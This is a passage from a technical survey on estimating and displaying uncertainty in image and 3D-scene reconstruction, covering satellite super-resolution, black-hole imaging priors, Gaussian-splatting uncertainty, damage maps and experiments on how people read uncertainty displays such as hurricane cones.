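All these guarantees are averages over cases like the held-out ones. A 90% range for brain scans holds for patients in general but may fail for most patients with a rare tumour. The guarantees also fail if the source of the cases changes. If a disaster leaves vehicles blocking 60% of places like the farm gate, the range from 100 to 148, which was meant to be right 75% of the time, is right only 40% of the time.

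### Searching for other scenes that fit

Iagaru and colleagues estimate how much the possible scenes differ, without using probabilities. Their method works with any reconstruction program because it uses only the forward model, a noise limit and a collection of realistic example images. One algorithm simulates the measurement of every example and keeps those whose simulated measurement matches the real one to within the noise limit. A second algorithm computes the distances between the remaining examples and returns the largest. As explained earlier, the worst-case error of any method is at least half this distance.

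Given a large collection of road images, the first algorithm would keep the empty road and the road with a vehicle, and the second would return 138.6. The user can also look at the two most different scenes and judge whether the difference matters. If the collection contained no vehicle, the second algorithm would return zero. As long as every example is realistic, the estimate can be too low but never too high. Iagaru and colleagues prove that it approaches the true value as the collection grows, provided that the sampling covers every kind of realistic scene.

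For large images, the collection may have to be enormous. Iagaru and colleagues searched more than 16,500 brain MRI slices, with simulated eightfold acceleration, for two whose measurements differed by no more than noise could explain, and found none. Even for the closest pairs, a trained network produced images with different details, so the measurements evidently differed by more than noise. They therefore had to build their own pairs by pasting details such as the pineal cyst from one scan into another. A radiologist could use the same procedure to check whether a reconstruction might have missed a cyst, but it works only for linear forward models and only for details the radiologist thinks to test.

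Satellite images are easier because they can be divided into small patches. Iagaru and colleagues had only 179 pairs of Sentinel-2-type images, but they split them into more than 160,000 patches of 16 × 16 fine pixels, each corresponding to 4 × 4 coarse ones. At this size the search found alternatives, including farmland in the middle of a forest, which is unlikely but physically possible. The method does not rank the forest above the farmland, because it has no information about which is more common. It also treats each patch separately, so the alternatives do not combine into a realistic landscape.

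### Changing the prior

Sometimes there is no ground truth. In April 2017 the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio antennas, observed M87\*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87. Each pair of antennas measures one component of the image, much like an entry in the k-space of an MRI scanner, and there were so few pairs that infinitely many images fit the data. No sharper picture of a black hole exists to use for training or calibration.

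Feng and colleagues responded by changing the prior and keeping everything else the same. They trained diffusion models on images of everyday objects, celebrity faces and two types of black-hole simulation. With each model they estimated the posterior for the real data, drew 128 images from it and measured the ring in them. The table gives some of the results in microarcseconds, a unit of angle.

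| Training images | Diameter, 6 April | Diameter, 10 April | Width, 6 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 41.2 ± 5.3 | 41.5 ± 6.5 | 12.4 ± 3.4 |
| Detailed simulations of gas flow | 41.2 ± 2.2 | 41.2 ± 2.0 | 9.1 ± 3.5 |
| Simplified model of a black hole | 42.6 ± 2.3 | 44.0 ± 2.8 | 19.7 ± 4.2 |
| Celebrity faces | 41.7 ± 8.1 | 55.0 ± 15.8 | 15.1 ± 6.6 |

All four priors gave a ring, even the one trained on faces, where the ring appeared as an eye. On 6 April all four diameters were close to 42. The ring's width ranged from 9 to 20, so it depended largely on the prior. Feng and Bouman explain in the magazine XRDS (2024) that readers can rely on the ring and its brighter lower side, because these appear under every assumption, but not on the wisps of gas from the simulations or the nose from the face model.

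The diameter estimates agreed less closely on 10 April, the day with the fewest observations, when the face model gave 55.0 ± 15.8. The error bars also depend on the prior. Given the same data, the model trained on detailed simulations had less than half the spread of the one trained on everyday objects, and its spread did not grow on 10 April. A narrow error bar may therefore only mean that the prior is rigid.

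Checking the fit to the data does not identify the better prior. In a test with simulated measurements of a double source, the everyday-object model and the face model fitted the data about equally well, scoring 0.96 and 0.99 on a measure where values near 1 indicate a good fit. But the everyday-object model's image had a correlation of 0.94 with the true image, while the face model's had a correlation of only 0.39.

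A feature can appear under every prior because the priors share an assumption. All four priors assumed a compact, centred object in a small field of view. Feng and colleagues suggest that, within such a field, the basic statistics that faces and everyday objects have in common may be enough to recover the ring. A real feature can also be missing under some priors. Three of the priors produced some brightness outside the ring to the south-west, but the simplified black-hole model did not. That model can produce only simple rings and crescents, so its result is weak evidence against the feature. Feng and colleagues conclude only that the feature depends on the prior.

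### Maps of what the data constrain

Changing the prior means training a new model each time. Fisher information shows more cheaply where the prior is in control. It measures how sharply a probability falls when a value changes. If a slight change to a pixel makes the fit to the measurement much worse, the data constrain that pixel tightly. The same calculation on the prior shows how tightly the training images constrain it. Sampson and Melchior (2023), in *Spotting Hallucinations in Inverse Problems with Data-Driven Priors*, subtract one from the other at the finished reconstruction:

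score = information from the prior − information from the data

A positive score means that the prior dominates. A pixel can have a low standard deviation because the sensor data constrain it or because the prior does, and the score distinguishes these two cases. The full calculation involves every pair of pixels, but Sampson and Melchior keep only the terms for single pixels and estimate them with random vectors of +1 and −1. This took about a quarter of a second on a laptop for one galaxy image.

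In their test, Sampson and Melchior deleted the right half of the galaxy image and had a diffusion model, trained on about 600,000 galaxies, fill it in. The map showed most of that half as dominated by the prior. The score was weakest in the central region, which contains much of the galaxy's light and so most of the invented detail. They attribute this to the training galaxies, which were mostly small. The prior gave a very high probability to dark outskirts but was uncertain about the centre, and the score is near zero where the prior is uncertain. The score is therefore highest where the prior is most certain, whether or not the model is inventing anything of interest there.

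Dropping the terms for pairs of pixels is a serious problem in super-resolution. The road pixel constrains only the average of its four cells, so raising one cell by 120 and lowering the others by 40 does not change the fit. The terms for pairs of cells capture this. If the noise on the road pixel has a standard deviation of 1, the remaining terms give each cell an information of (1/4)² = 0.0625, as though the sensor had constrained each cell slightly. Sampson and Melchior leave out the terms for pairs because they are typically small in imaging, but for a coarse pixel they are exactly as large as the terms for single cells.

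*Local Information Operators for Spatial Identifiability in Distributed-Parameter Inverse Problems* (2026) uses a standard method that avoids this problem by comparing data and prior for whole patterns of change. The data dominate when the ratio is far above 1, and the prior dominates when it is far below 1. The ratio is zero for the pattern that swaps the empty road for the vehicle.

This kind of map cannot show whether the vehicle is there. *Estimating and using information in inverse problems* (2022) points out that the information from the data depends on the forward model and the noise, not on the values the sensor measured. Engineers can therefore use the map to plan a measurement, but it is the same whether the road is empty or blocked.

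### Three checks on an enlarged aerial image

Developers who publish a reconstruction method often use simpler checks for invented structure. Sun and colleagues ran three on their aerial scene in California. They had reduced the photographs from 0.6-metre to 3-metre pixels, so the method reconstructed 25 output pixels from each input pixel, and the originals served as ground truth.

One check was to shrink the output again and compare it with the original at the same coarse resolution. The output scored 20.4 decibels, against 18.1 and 17.8 for two methods that process the image in separate tiles, and 42.0 for plain enlargement with no added detail. Most of the gap came from a drift in colour across the whole scene, and a simple correction that forces the output to agree with the input raised the score to 45.1. Sun and colleagues state that detail finer than a coarse pixel does not affect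 the score, so this check would miss a vehicle on darkened tarmac.

They also mapped the errors against the original and looked for compact bright blobs, which would indicate an added or missing object. They saw none. This check can catch an added or missing vehicle on darkened tarmac, but it requires the original, which nobody has in normal use. It also relies on someone spotting the blob by eye, and a car covers only about 3 × 8 of the scene's 21 million pixels.

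For the last check, Sun and colleagues used a program that finds iceplant, an invasive plant. The overlap between the areas marked by the program and by experts was 0.755 on the enlarged image and 0.758 on the original, where 1 is perfect. On the enlarged image, 87.3% of the area the program marked was iceplant, compared with 83.7% on the original. Sun and colleagues argue that invented vegetation would have lowered this figure. But the program found only 84.9% of the real iceplant on the enlarged image, compared with 88.9% on the original, so some plants may have disappeared or become harder to recognise. An invented shed or a missing vehicle would hardly change any of these numbers. All three checks used a single draw of a single scene, so they don't show how much another draw would differ.

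### Which numbers survive a change in the world

The methods can be compared directly on the road after the disaster. The training images and held-out examples date from before the disaster, when 20% of places had a vehicle, compared with 60% now.

| Method | Result before the disaster | Result after the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draws with a vehicle | 20%, correct | 20%, should be 60% |
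| Conformal range with a 75% target | right 80% of the time | right 40% of the time |
| Largest distance between scenes that fit | 138.6, correct | 138.6, still correct |
| Information from the data about the swap | none, correct | none, still correct |

The results that remain correct show only that the pixel is not enough to determine whether a vehicle is there. That limit comes from the sensor, which the disaster did not change. The only probability in the table, the share of draws, is wrong because it came from the old prior. Changing the prior would help if one of the models had been trained on disaster areas, but the crew would then see 20% from one model and 60% from another without knowing which to believe.

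New calibration data would correct the 20% estimate. Checking it to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires visiting about 62 sites that the program had given a 20% chance and that are similar to the intended landing site. None of these methods gives a trustworthy probability that the vehicle is there unless the prior or the calibration data match the case at hand.

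## Estimating uncertainty in 3D scenes and maps

Suppose a drone flies along the road from the earlier examples and takes thirty photographs, and a program fits a 3D scene to them. A stone wall beside the farm gate hides a strip of ground in every photograph. In the finished scene, the helicopter crew can move the virtual camera above the wall and look down on that strip. They have a reason to look, since an obstacle could easily be there. The program will draw something in the strip because it gives every pixel of every view a colour.

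Uncertainty is harder to estimate for a 3D scene than for a flat image, for two reasons. The coarse satellite pixel fixed the average brightness of the four cells beneath it, but no photograph gives any information about the strip behind the wall. Engineers also usually test a 3D scene by comparing its views with photographs they held back from the fitting. These photographs exist only for places where a camera has been, so the tests include few views like the one from above the wall.

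### How far a surface could move

Bayes' Rays, which Lily Goli and colleagues published in 2024 for radiance fields, measures how much freedom the photographs leave. *Predictive Photometric Uncertainty in Gaussian Splatting for Novel View Synthesis* summarises the idea as treating uncertainty as the variation in the volume that the photographs allow. A program takes a finished scene and works out how far each part of it could shift before the drawn views stopped matching the photographs. It relies on the Laplace approximation, which treats the probability around the fitted scene as a bell curve. The curve is narrow if a small shift spoils the match and wide if it doesn't. For one surface that can move only forwards or backwards, the calculation reduces to

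1/s² = 1/s₀² + Σᵢ (gᵢ/σ)²

Here s is the remaining uncertainty about the surface's position, and s₀ is the uncertainty before any photographs. The surface shifts by gᵢ pixels in photograph i for each metre it moves, and σ is the noise in pixels.

Suppose that before any photographs are taken, we assume the wall could be 10 metres out of place, and that the noise is one pixel. A photograph taken from straight ahead hardly changes when the wall moves towards or away from the camera, so its g is close to zero and s stays at about 10 metres. A photograph from the side, in which the wall shifts by 5 pixels per metre, reduces s to 0.2 metres. A hundred more photographs from straight ahead would reduce it by almost nothing. For the ground behind the wall, g is zero in every photograph, so s stays at the assumed 10 metres.

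This kind of calculation finds weakly supported surfaces in an already reconstructed scene, but it only covers shifts in what that scene contains. If the fitted scene shows bare ground behind the wall, the calculation can't account for the possibility that a vehicle is parked there.

FisherRF applies a related idea to Gaussian splatting, using the Fisher information described earlier. *Predictive Photometric Uncertainty* compared FisherRF's estimates with actual colour errors on Mip-NeRF 360, a standard set of nine indoor and outdoor scenes, and found almost no correlation (−0.055). Part of the reason may be that the test measures errors in colour rather than position. Photographs of a plain white wall give little information about its distance, but the wall comes out white wherever the program puts it, so an estimate can correctly mark the wall's position as uncertain and still fail to match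 the colour error.

### Learning from errors on the photographs

*Predictive Photometric Uncertainty* starts from the errors that remain after fitting. The program draws the scene from the position of each photograph, compares the drawing with the photograph, and records the error at each pixel. It then freezes the scene, gives each blob an extra value u, and blends these values as it blends colours, to give each pixel an uncertainty U. An optimiser adjusts the blobs' values until U matches the recorded errors as closely as possible. Using all the photographs together helps identify which blob caused an error. Suppose two blobs supply 70% and 30% of one pixel's colour, and the error there is 0.07. If the error is zero at another pixel that only the 30% blob covers, the fit gives the 30% blob a value of 0 and the 70% blob a value of 0.1. A method that handled each pixel separately would assign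 error to both blobs.

The value can vary with the viewing direction, which takes 16 numbers per blob and adds about 13% to the training time. On the Mip-NeRF 360 scenes, the AUSE was 0.33 (zero is a perfect ranking of the errors), compared with 0.52 for the best of three rival methods. The correlation with the true colour error was 0.37, and no rival did better than 0.12. This is a clear improvement, but the correlation accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the errors.

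This approach can fail completely when there are few photographs. A scene has so many adjustable blobs that it can match four photographs almost perfectly while the shapes are wrong, so the recorded errors fall towards zero and the map shows low uncertainty where it should be highest. The researchers therefore added a penalty that pulls u towards 1, the largest possible error, in directions that no photograph covers. In a test with four widely spaced photographs, the penalty improved the ranking, but its best strength depended on the type of error. It was between 0.16 and 0.32 for plain colour differences and 10.24 for structural differences, such as blur or misplaced edges. The researchers also had to set the uncertainty to 1 by hand wherever the view showed only background, because there were no blobs there to hold a value.

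Other methods build the uncertainty into the scene. Jia and colleagues, for example, give each blob a probability distribution that narrows as the evidence for the blob grows. Their program estimates that evidence from the blob's opacity and size, not from the number of photographs that show it, so the distribution may be too narrow where the fit has put a large, opaque blob in a poorly photographed area. When the program draws samples, it moves and reshapes the blobs but keeps their colours and opacities, so a sample can't contain an object that the fitted scene lacks.

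Jia and colleagues also trained three separate scenes on the same photographs and used the differences between them as the uncertainty estimate. This ranked errors better than the distributions did, with an AUSE of 0.019 compared with 0.029. However, its 95% ranges contained only about half of the pixels, while those from the distributions contained nearly all. Training also took 40 minutes instead of 14.

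In *Evidential Neural Radiance Fields*, Duan and Wong (2026) trained a network to estimate two uncertainties at every point in a radiance field, one from noise in the data and one from lack of knowledge. In an outdoor scene built from tourist-style photographs, uncertainty from noise was high for passing pedestrians and a changing sky, while uncertainty from lack of knowledge was high for trees that a gate had hidden from most of the cameras. The helicopter crew needs this distinction because another photograph would help with the trees but not with the sky.

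Duan and Wong estimate a pixel's uncertainty by adding up the variances of the points along the line of sight, each multiplied by the square of that point's share in the colour. This assumes that errors at neighbouring points are independent, which they acknowledge is not quite true. If ten points each supply a tenth of the colour and have a variance of 1, the formula gives the pixel a variance of 0.1. If all ten points were wrong in the same way, the variance would be 1, and the formula's standard deviation would be about a third of the correct value. Errors at neighbouring points on a badly placed surface are probably correlated.

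In their comparison, an ensemble ranked colour errors better than the new method on two of three sets of scenes and slightly worse on the third. Dropout was worse than the ensemble on all three. The network learned its knowledge values from the photographs, so its value for a place no camera saw is an extrapolation.

### Guaranteed bounds on colour error

None of these methods promises that its numbers will hold on new views. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QuantileGS*, add such a promise with conformal prediction. They split the photographs into one group for fitting, one for calibration and one for the final test. After fitting and freezing the scene, the program gives each blob two extra values and draws two maps from them. One map estimates the median colour error at each pixel. The other estimates a level that the error should stay below 90% of the time. The gap between them shows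 how widely the errors vary at that pixel. On the calibration photographs, where the true colours are known, the program computes for each pixel

score = (error − upper estimate) / gap

and takes the 90% quantile of these scores, c. For a new view, the bound at each pixel is the upper estimate plus c times the gap. If the two estimates are 0.02 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is 1.4, the bound is 0.05 + 1.4 × 0.03 = 0.092. Pixels with a small gap get a small correction.

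The table shows the results for a 90% target, with the average bound converted to the 0–255 brightness scale. LLFF has eight scenes photographed from the front, and LF has four.

| Photographs | Pixels within the bound, before calibration | After | Average bound, before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLFF | 69.6% | 89.6% | 11 | 25 |
| Mip-NeRF 360 | 80.1% | 92.1% | 13 | 24 |
| LF | 96.3% | 96.4% | 17 | 18 |

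The first two rows show how overconfident the learned estimates were. Coverage also varied between scenes, which the averages don't show. For a tree stump in Mip-NeRF 360, the bound had to grow from 11 to 34 to raise coverage from 64% to 91%. Six of the eight LLFF scenes stayed below 90% after calibration, and the lowest reached 84.6%. On LLFF and Mip-NeRF 360, QuantileGS also produced the least accurate pictures of the five methods compared, probably because photographs reserved for calibration can't be used to build the scene.

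As usual with conformal prediction, the 90% is an average, not a guarantee for any particular view, and it holds only if new pixels resemble the calibration pixels. Xu and colleagues note that keeping the photographs separate does not ensure this. In the LLFF and Mip-NeRF 360 tests, every eighth photograph served as a test view, so the test positions lay among the positions used for fitting. A view from above the wall would show the hidden strip, and the calibration photographs contain no pixels like those in the strip, so the 90% doesn't apply there.

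### The right colour in the wrong place

Even a perfect bound on colour error would not show whether the scene's shape is right. Suppose a drone photographs a plain grey barn from a few neighbouring positions, so close that grey fills every frame. A fitted scene with the barn 20 metres away and one with it 40 metres away would both have zero colour error, but one of them misplaces the barn by 20 metres, which matters to a pilot who wants to know whether the rotor will clear it. According to *Predictive Photometric Uncertainty*, when there are few photographs, a very low error on them often masks poor geometry.

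Average coverage is also a poor safeguard for thin objects. Bounds with 90% coverage may fail on 10% of an image's pixels, but a power line one pixel wide running across a 1,000 × 1,000 image covers 0.1% of them. Leaving the line out of the scene entirely would account for only one hundredth of the allowed failures.

Rendering a scene's depth as well as its colour can help reveal such errors. In *Auto3R*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict where a rendered view is wrong from the view and its depth map. For training, they rendered 3,000 computer-modelled objects, fitted scenes to 12 to 25 views of each, and compared further views with the known truth. They argue that both inputs are needed, because texture and lighting can mislead the colour-based estimate, while the depth-based estimate handles flaws in colour poorly. Their system uses the combined estimate to decide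 where a camera should go next. With 20 views per object, its pictures scored 27.0 decibels on average, against 23.9 for the best rival, with a similar advantage in the worst 5% of views. These scores measure the pictures, not the shape, so they don't show how much the geometry improved.

The networks learned to recognise visible flaws such as blur, ghosting and distorted depth. Generative cleanup removes these flaws, for example by replacing a floating blob with a believable hedge, so uncertainty after cleanup has to be estimated some other way.

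### Scenes that a generator has completed

FixAnything, a system by Vuong and colleagues, uses a video generator to repair rendered views. Its mask lists the frames that came from photographs, which the generator leaves unchanged and uses as a guide for repairing the others. When one good frame was missing from the mask, a wet-floor sign vanished, and a frame ten positions later also lost content. Across the test scenes, working without the mask lowered the score by 1.3 decibels.

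The system takes the mask as input but returns only a finished video, so a viewer can't tell which frames were photographs. The mask also marks only whole frames, while a typical new view mixes surfaces that several photographs show with corners that no photograph shows.

The formula for drawing blobs could preserve this distinction. If each blob were labelled 1 when its colour came from a photograph and 0 when it came from a generator, blending the labels in the same way as the colours would give the photographed share of each pixel. For example, a photographed blob with an opacity of 0.7 in front of an opaque generated one would give a share of 70%. In practice, an optimiser often adjusts the same blob to fit both photographs and generated views, so the label would have to be a fraction.

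In a preliminary test, Vuong and colleagues also checked whether a generator's outputs vary more where it invents content. They ran the generator five times on the same input with different random starting noise and measured how much each pixel varied. Sky and ground varied little, while buildings, which had several plausible completions, varied a lot. They then compared the results with held-back photographs, using scenes built from six photographs each. The quarter of the pixels that varied least matched the photographs better, scoring 25.7 decibels, compared with 14.4 for the quarter that varied most.

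A decibel score of this kind states the typical error as a fraction of the full brightness range, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 20 · log₁₀(255 / typical error)

A score of 25.7 corresponds to a typical error of about 13 on the scale from 0 to 255, and 14.4 to about 49. The gap of 11.3 decibels therefore means that errors in the least certain quarter were nearly four times as large. An error of 13 is a slight difference in shade. With a typical error of 49, many pixels are far off, some of them probably because the picture shows the wrong thing. For comparison, the pale vehicle on the road differed from the empty tarmac by 120. (The scores are averages, so the conversion is approximate.)

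This result is encouraging because the method needs no extra training and works on a system that invents a lot. But the certain regions were largely sky and ground, which are easy to draw, so part of the gap may reflect how hard each subject is to draw rather than the generator's uncertainty. The limits of repeated sampling apply here too. Five runs from one prior can easily all leave out an unlikely vehicle behind the wall, and the map would then mark the empty ground as certain. One run on a 61-frame clip takes about five minutes on a high-end processor, so five runs take 26 minutes, although a shortened version with similar scores needs under three minutes for all five.

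Another part of the training may make inventions harder to spot. An early version of the generator sometimes drew a tree-like structure that changed place and shape from frame to frame. Vuong and colleagues had a program work out the camera positions from each generated video and trained the generator to prefer videos that gave the right positions. In their example, the shifting structure disappeared and the video matched the real scene closely. But because the training rewards consistency, an invented tree that stayed in one place would pass the same check and look more convincing than one that moved.

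### Choosing where to look next

An uncertainty estimate can also tell a robot or a drone where to take its next photograph. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Matisse*, do this with a model that generates complete 3D objects, including the sides that no camera has seen. Their method does not compare several completions. It measures how strongly the photographs support each location in the object, using the weights with which the model links image features to a grid of 4,096 locations. If E is the total weight for a location, its uncertainty is

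U = α / (α + E)

with α set to 1. A location without any support has an uncertainty of 1. With a total weight of 1 it has 0.5, and with a total weight of 3 it has 0.25. For each possible camera position, the program adds up the uncertainties of the locations that the camera would see, and it favours positions with a high total that are far from earlier ones. Scoring one position takes about a thousandth of a second.

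Matisse reduced the average distance between the reconstructed and true surfaces by 12.7%, 3.8% and 9.2% on three test sets, compared with the best rival on each. On the first two, the best rival was a random choice of views. Several established planners based on uncertainty did worse than random choice with the same generative model, perhaps because they were designed for scenes without generated parts. By contrast, when Jia and colleagues added 16 views to ordinary Gaussian splatting scenes, views chosen using their uncertainty estimate scored 20.8 decibels, compared with 20.0 for evenly spaced views. A planner that works with one kind of reconstruction may therefore not work with another.

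Matisse's uncertainty is useful for choosing views but is a weak indicator of the size of the error at a given point. Across about 900,000 surface points, its rank correlation with the geometric error was 0.27. When Yu and colleagues progressively blurred a photograph of a bottle, the average uncertainty rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. Matisse also counts repeated photographs from nearly the same spot as new evidence. Yu and colleagues limit this by counting at most five photographs per location, and they acknowledge that the method does not model the overlap between views.

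The score also covers only locations that the generator has filled. If the generator puts nothing in the strip behind the wall, that strip adds no uncertainty, and only the preference for distant camera positions might send the drone there.

### Maps of what has changed

A damage map compares a place before and after an event, and errors in the "before" picture can look like damage. *Predictive Photometric Uncertainty* tests this problem on general scenes, not disaster areas. One program builds a 3D scene from earlier photographs and draws it from the position of each later photograph. Another compares the two pictures and gives each pixel a change score between 0 and 1. Blurred or distorted parts of the drawn view produce high scores where nothing has changed, so the researchers multiplied each score by 1 − U, where U is the pixel's estimated uncertainty, before applying a threshold of 0.5.

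The change maps became more accurate with all four detection methods tested. For a simple comparison of image features, the overlap between detected and true changes rose from 0.278 to 0.359, where 1 is perfect. The best existing method improved less, from 0.486 to 0.498.

The multiplication also hides real changes. Suppose a roof has collapsed, and the change score there is 0.8 with an uncertainty of 0.4. Multiplying 0.8 by (1 − 0.4) gives 0.48, which is below the threshold, so the map shows the house as unchanged. A rescue team would read this as "no damage", although the program has found that the house is probably damaged and that the earlier picture is unreliable there. The program could instead use the same two numbers to make a map that labels each area as changed, unchanged or unknown. A benchmark of this kind won't encourage anyone to build such a map, because an overlap score gives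 no credit for "unknown".

Thresholds also distort totals. If a calibrated program gives each of 200 houses a 30% chance of damage, a map that shows the more probable state of each house shows no damage, although the expected number of damaged houses is 60. If the houses were independent, the true number would lie between about 47 and 73 in 95% of such cases. But the program estimated all 200 probabilities from the same photographs, so a single mistake, such as reading shadows as intact roofs, could affect every house. The range for the total would then be much wider, even though each 30% was calibrated.

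A robot that builds a map as it moves can also correct its uncertainty estimates. Xu and colleagues tested this in digital copies of eight rooms and offices. At regular intervals, their program reserved 5% of the pixels in a new frame and checked how many had errors within the stated bounds. If the share was below 90%, it widened the next bounds slightly, and if it was above 90%, it narrowed them. Average coverage was 89.6%, compared with 87.9% with fixed calibration.

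Calibrating the uncertainty bounds did not help the robot locate itself more accurately. Its average position error was 0.34 centimetres when it used no uncertainty, 0.28 with uncalibrated bounds that were too wide, and 0.29 with calibrated ones. The relative sizes of the bounds seem to have been enough for weighting one pixel against another. Correct absolute sizes matter when someone compares a bound with a fixed limit, such as the clearance a rotor needs.

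The robot gets corrections automatically, because every new frame shows the true colours of what the map predicted. A damage map could improve in the same way, but only after someone has inspected the houses.

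## Ways of showing uncertainty and how people read them

The program that drew the road can calculate a 20% chance that a vehicle is beside the farm gate. That figure helps the helicopter crew only if they read it correctly. Designers have six main ways to show it, and in experiments people have made consistent mistakes in reading several of them.

### Six displays of one road

The coarse pixel is consistent with either an empty road or a road with a pale vehicle in one of the pixel's four cells. The table shows what the crew would see with each kind of display.

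| Display | What the crew sees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Colour or hatching over uncertain areas | Strong red on the cell by the gate, pale red on the other three | It shows where the picture may be wrong, without showing what might be there |
| Blurring or fading | A faint pale patch by the gate | The patch could pass for worn tarmac or poor focus |
| Leaving the area blank | Four grey cells in the middle of the road | The 80% chance of a clear road disappears too |
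| Several versions, side by side or in sequence | Five pictures, one of them with a vehicle | It takes space or time, and one picture may stick in the mind |
| A stated probability | "Vehicle on road: 20%" | It covers only the object that somebody chose in advance |
| A written caution | "Detail smaller than one satellite pixel is estimated" | It is the same for every road in the image |

Uncertainty maps usually use colour, but it competes with the colours of the picture underneath. One way round this is a value-suppressing palette, whose colours differ clearly where the program is certain and fade towards the same pale shade where it is not. *Transparent Risks* (Matzen and Tuft) compares this type of palette with text, plain hue and transparency. On a damage map, houses with strong evidence would be plainly red or green, while those with weak evidence would all look much the same, so a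 rescue team could not mistake a weakly supported "undamaged" for a firm one.

Fading an object to show that it is doubtful has the same drawback as using an averaging network. If the program draws the vehicle scene at 20% opacity over the empty road, the result is exactly the smudge that such a network produces.

Blanking makes clear what the sensor missed, but someone has to decide how uncertain an area must be before it is blanked. In a satellite image enlarged from 10-metre to 1-metre pixels, a strict rule would blank nearly everything of interest. The endoscopy masks described earlier had this problem, covering almost the whole picture.

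Showing several versions of a reconstruction can mislead if they are drawn at random. If there is a 20% chance that a vehicle was on the road, five random draws will all show an empty road about a third of the time. A designer showing five pictures should instead choose them to match the probabilities, so that one includes a vehicle. Showing a 5% chance this way would take twenty pictures.

### Boundaries that look like the edge of the danger

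The most studied display of uncertainty on a map is the "cone of uncertainty" that the US National Hurricane Center publishes for each storm. The cone starts at the storm's present position and widens along the forecast track. Its width is based on forecast errors from the past five years, and the storm's centre has about a 66% chance of staying inside it. The cone does not show the storm's size. Alberto Cairo, a data visualization expert, told MIT Technology Review that people commonly assume it marks the area under threat.

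Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested whether people read a storm forecast cone as showing the storm getting larger. Of 182 students, some saw the cone and others saw a bundle of possible storm tracks computed from the same forecast. A red dot marked an oil rig, and participants judged how large or how strong the storm would be if it reached the rig. Neither display indicated that the storm would change, but 70% of those who saw the cone agreed that the display showed the storm getting larger, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks. Those who saw the cone also rated the storm's later size 0.69 steps higher on a nine-step scale.

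Only 39% of the cone group recognised that the cone's widening means forecasters are less sure of the path further ahead, compared with 53% of the group with the tracks.

Padilla and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by the same group that compared five displays and asked participants about damage. With any of three versions of the cone, participants expected more damage at the centre of the path later in the forecast, while with the bundle of tracks they expected less. Removing the centre line or shading the cone by probability did not eliminate the effect.

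A boundary also suggests that the area outside it is safe. In another hurricane experiment, people's sense that they needed to evacuate or prepare dropped sharply with distance when they looked at a cone, which fits the idea that they see the danger as contained within its edge. When they looked at animated possible paths, this sense declined gradually, and far more people well away from the centre saw a need to prepare. People misread ranges in general the same way. *Where Are You?*, a study of the blue dot that marks a phone's position on a map, describes the common belief that every place inside a range is equally likely and every place outside it is impossible.

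If an analyst draws a red outline around the four doubtful cells of road, the helicopter crew may take it for the size of the obstacle, or land just beyond the line. Padilla and colleagues recommend summary displays for cases where nobody could mistake a boundary of uncertainty for a physical one, but people could make that mistake with nearly any shape drawn on a picture of real ground.

### Several possible scenes

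Displays that show individual possibilities avoid the false boundary, but people give too much weight to the possibilities they happen to see. In a further experiment by Padilla and colleagues, 43 students saw a bundle of hurricane tracks with two oil rigs and chose the rig that would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the bundle. Participants chose it 99.7% of the time when one of the drawn tracks ran through it, but only 64% of the time when a track ran through the farther rig instead. The result held in a repeat with 35 students who could also answer "equal damage", where 55% of those who picked a rig chose the nearer one.

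Storm tracks show only a sample of the paths a storm could take, and a handful of reconstructions likewise shows only a sample of the possible scenes. If vehicles can stop anywhere along a kilometre of road but five reconstructions happen to show them at two places, a crew choosing where to land may avoid those two places and land between them with too much confidence.

Animation makes it harder to fix on any single version, because each appears only briefly. In an online experiment, 288 people in three groups saw the same invented seawater measurements. One group saw an animation whose frames each showed one possible outcome for 0.4 seconds. Another saw error bars, which mark the average and a range that holds 95% of the values. The third saw violin plots, whose width shows how common each value is. Participants could take their time, and those watching the animation could pause it.

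The displays differed most when the question involved two quantities at once. When asked how often B was larger than A, people who saw the animation were wrong by 9 to 13 percentage points on average, while those who saw error bars or violin plots were wrong by 35 to 63. The gap was widest when A and B rose and fell together, because the static charts drew each quantity separately and could not show the link. The four cells of the road are linked in the same way, and every frame of an animation shows that link, while a map of standard deviations cannot.

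Animation was worse than error bars, which mark the average with a line, for finding the average of one widely scattered quantity. The typical error was 9.6 units with animation and 2.1 with error bars. The study's tasks also involved reading off numbers rather than making a choice with consequences. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) reports two follow-up experiments in which animation also helped people judge trends.

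Animated draws take time to watch. The crew would need 59 draws to be reasonably sure of seeing a vehicle that has a 5% chance of appearing in each one, which takes 24 seconds at 0.4 seconds a frame. Estimating a 20% chance to within 8 percentage points takes about 100 frames, or 40 seconds. Some people also dislike moving maps. In an early test of maps that flickered between all the data and only the most certain data, users found them helpful overall, but some called them annoying.

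### Probabilities, advice and trust

A stated probability is the most compact display, and the best evidence for it comes from weather forecasts. In *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), 304 students played the manager of a company that keeps a town's roads free of ice. On each of 120 simulated winter days, they saw the forecast low for that night and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and an untreated freeze cost $6,000, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was above one in six. Students earned a few dollars of real money for good decisions.

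All the students saw the temperature. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage, a third saw that chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), and a fourth saw a recommendation on whether to salt. The table covers the 150 students who began with the more accurate forecasts. The loss is the average daily gap between a student's decisions and the best possible ones, and trust is on a scale from 1 to 5.

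| Forecast included | Avoidable loss per day | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 |
| Recommendation | $293 | 2.21 |
| Chance as a percentage | $223 | 2.58 |
| Chance as a frequency | $205 | 2.82 |

People given a probability or a frequency decided better and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only the temperature. The recommendation made no significant difference to decisions or trust, even though it followed the one-in-six rule and a student who always took it would have had no avoidable loss. Students read that the system took account of costs and uncertainty, but they had no figures to check. A program that marks a road "clear" or "not clear" without showing the 20% gives the crew the same kind of advice.

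But the display made little difference once people had learned to doubt the source. Among students who began with a run of less accurate forecasts, the four groups performed about equally badly. These students also trusted the later, more accurate forecasts less, rating them 2.36 for trust, compared with 2.86 from students who had seen those forecasts first.

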